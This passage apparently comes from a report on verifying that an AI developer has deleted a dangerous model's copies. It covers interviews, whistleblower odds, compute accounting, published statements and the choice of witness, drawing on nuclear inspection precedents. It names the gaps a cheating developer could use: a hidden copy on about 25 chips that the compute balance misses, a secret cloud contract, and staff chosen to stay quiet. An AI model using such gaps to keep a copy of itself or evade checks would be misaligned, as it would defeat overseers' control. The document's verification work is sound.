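Interviews can reveal copies that no test of a known machine could find. The witness should speak to people one at a time, starting with those on the access list, and include some who have left the company. UNSCOM accused Iraq of coaching interviewees, so it helps to ask questions that nobody can rehearse for. For example, the witness could ask staff what they were doing on a particular day without revealing that a log has an unexplained entry for it, much as the IAEA's team held back its finding of uranium traces near Potchefstroom.

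Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and could check a wide range of claims. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. They list whistleblowers and interviews among six ways to verify an agreement, and consider both relatively simple, with precedents elsewhere, but call their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

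The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden copy has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports it is

*1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64*

With three people, the chance that at least one talks falls to 0.14, if each has a 5 per cent chance of talking. The 5 per cent is an invented figure, and a careful cheat would pick the three people least likely to talk. Training a large model takes many people, so a secret training run might well come out, but one person can copy a finished model. Whistleblower programmes are therefore likely to work better against a company that plans to keep a model than against a single employee who takes it home.

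### Checking that nobody trains the model again

To rule out retraining, outsiders would have to watch the developer's chips for months or years after the deletion. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and inspectors check it. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left over for a forbidden training run. To check an entry, inspectors might re-run part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust.

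This is a material balance for computing. In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how it used 95 per cent of them, about 1.1 million are unexplained. If retraining the deleted model would take 5 million, the developer can't have retrained it there during those 90 days.

The same balance could not rule out that someone was running a hidden copy. Twenty-five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can just hold a 2-terabyte model. Running them for the full 90 days would take 54,000 chip-hours, or 0.25 per cent of the total, far less than the unexplained 5 per cent. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their methods are aimed at training and large-scale use rather than at one copy on a few machines.

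Even for training, the balance depends on knowing how much computing a new run would need. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a fifth of the computing, 1.1 million chip-hours would be enough. Scher and Thiergart list such improvements among the main difficulties, along with methods for spreading one training run over many small data centres. They think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that most of the other methods in their report need years of research.

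Compute accounting was designed for agreements between governments, and a single developer could not provide it for every data centre it might rent. The developer could open its own data centres to inspectors and ask its cloud providers to confirm what it had used. The main remaining gap would be a secret contract with another provider, which invoices and bank records might help to uncover.

### The statement and the records

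After the tests and interviews, the developer and the witness should each publish a statement. The developer would say what the model could do, how many copies the developer had made, and when and how it erased each one. The witness would say which of those claims it had checked. The witness should also give numbers where it can, such as how many of the listed copies it could not trace. The IAEA gave no figures for the discrepancies in South Africa's uranium.

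The witness should also say what it could not check. Following the IAEA's careful wording in South Africa, it could say that every listed copy was gone and that it had found no sign of others. It should not say that the model no longer exists anywhere, because no one could know that.

Even the IAEA lost most of its team's notes from South Africa, so the developer and the witness should each keep a full set of the records. A third party could hold the hashes to show that neither had changed its copy.

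Those records might help someone rebuild the model, which would defeat the purpose of deleting it, but most of them need not contain anything dangerous. Serial numbers, dates, hashes and access lists show what happened to the copies without explaining how to train the model, just as South Africa's uranium accounts did not explain how to build a bomb. The training code and data are harder to handle. Inspectors might need them to re-run part of the developer's work, but anyone who stole them would have much of what they needed to rebuild the model. The developer could let the witness read the material specific to the dangerous model and then destroy it, as South Africa did with its weapon papers. It would probably want to keep the general methods for its next model.

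### Who could be the witness

The witness would need enough technical skill to run the tests and enough independence for others to believe the result. In South Africa, Commandant De Bruyn apparently had only Basson's word for what was in Project Coast's drums. The president whose government owned the nuclear bombs chose Wynand Mouton to audit their dismantling.

A government institute that already tests AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would have the necessary skill and no financial interest in the developer. Foreign governments might still suspect it of keeping a copy of the weights for its own country's intelligence agencies. That suspicion would have some basis, because American intelligence penetrated the inspections in Iraq. A private auditor might worry them less, but the developer would be paying the auditor.

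Outside evaluators stationed inside the company could also serve as witnesses. They could be present in an emergency, and might have seen the model working before anyone decided to delete it. But they would depend on the company for daily access, which could make them reluctant to accuse it of cheating. For a model that worried several governments, two witnesses from different countries would be more convincing than any one witness. The tests on South Africa's uranium records were harder to dismiss because laboratories in several countries ran them.

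Developers may fear that a witness would leak or steal the model. The tests can reduce that risk because the witness never has to take the weights away. The developer's own machine can compute the hash while the witness watches. In Perito and Tsudik's shorter test, random data goes in and only a brief checksum comes out, so little information could be smuggled out. The witness's equipment can stay behind for the developer to destroy. The witness would still learn where the developer keeps its models and how it guards them, and would have to keep that secret, as Robert Kelley did with South Africa's bomb designs.

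The witness would need the right to enter any room, seal machines, unplug cables and interview staff without a manager present, and should be free to publish any refusal. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, outsiders can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. A developer that invites a witness but keeps one server room locked should expect people to draw the same conclusion.
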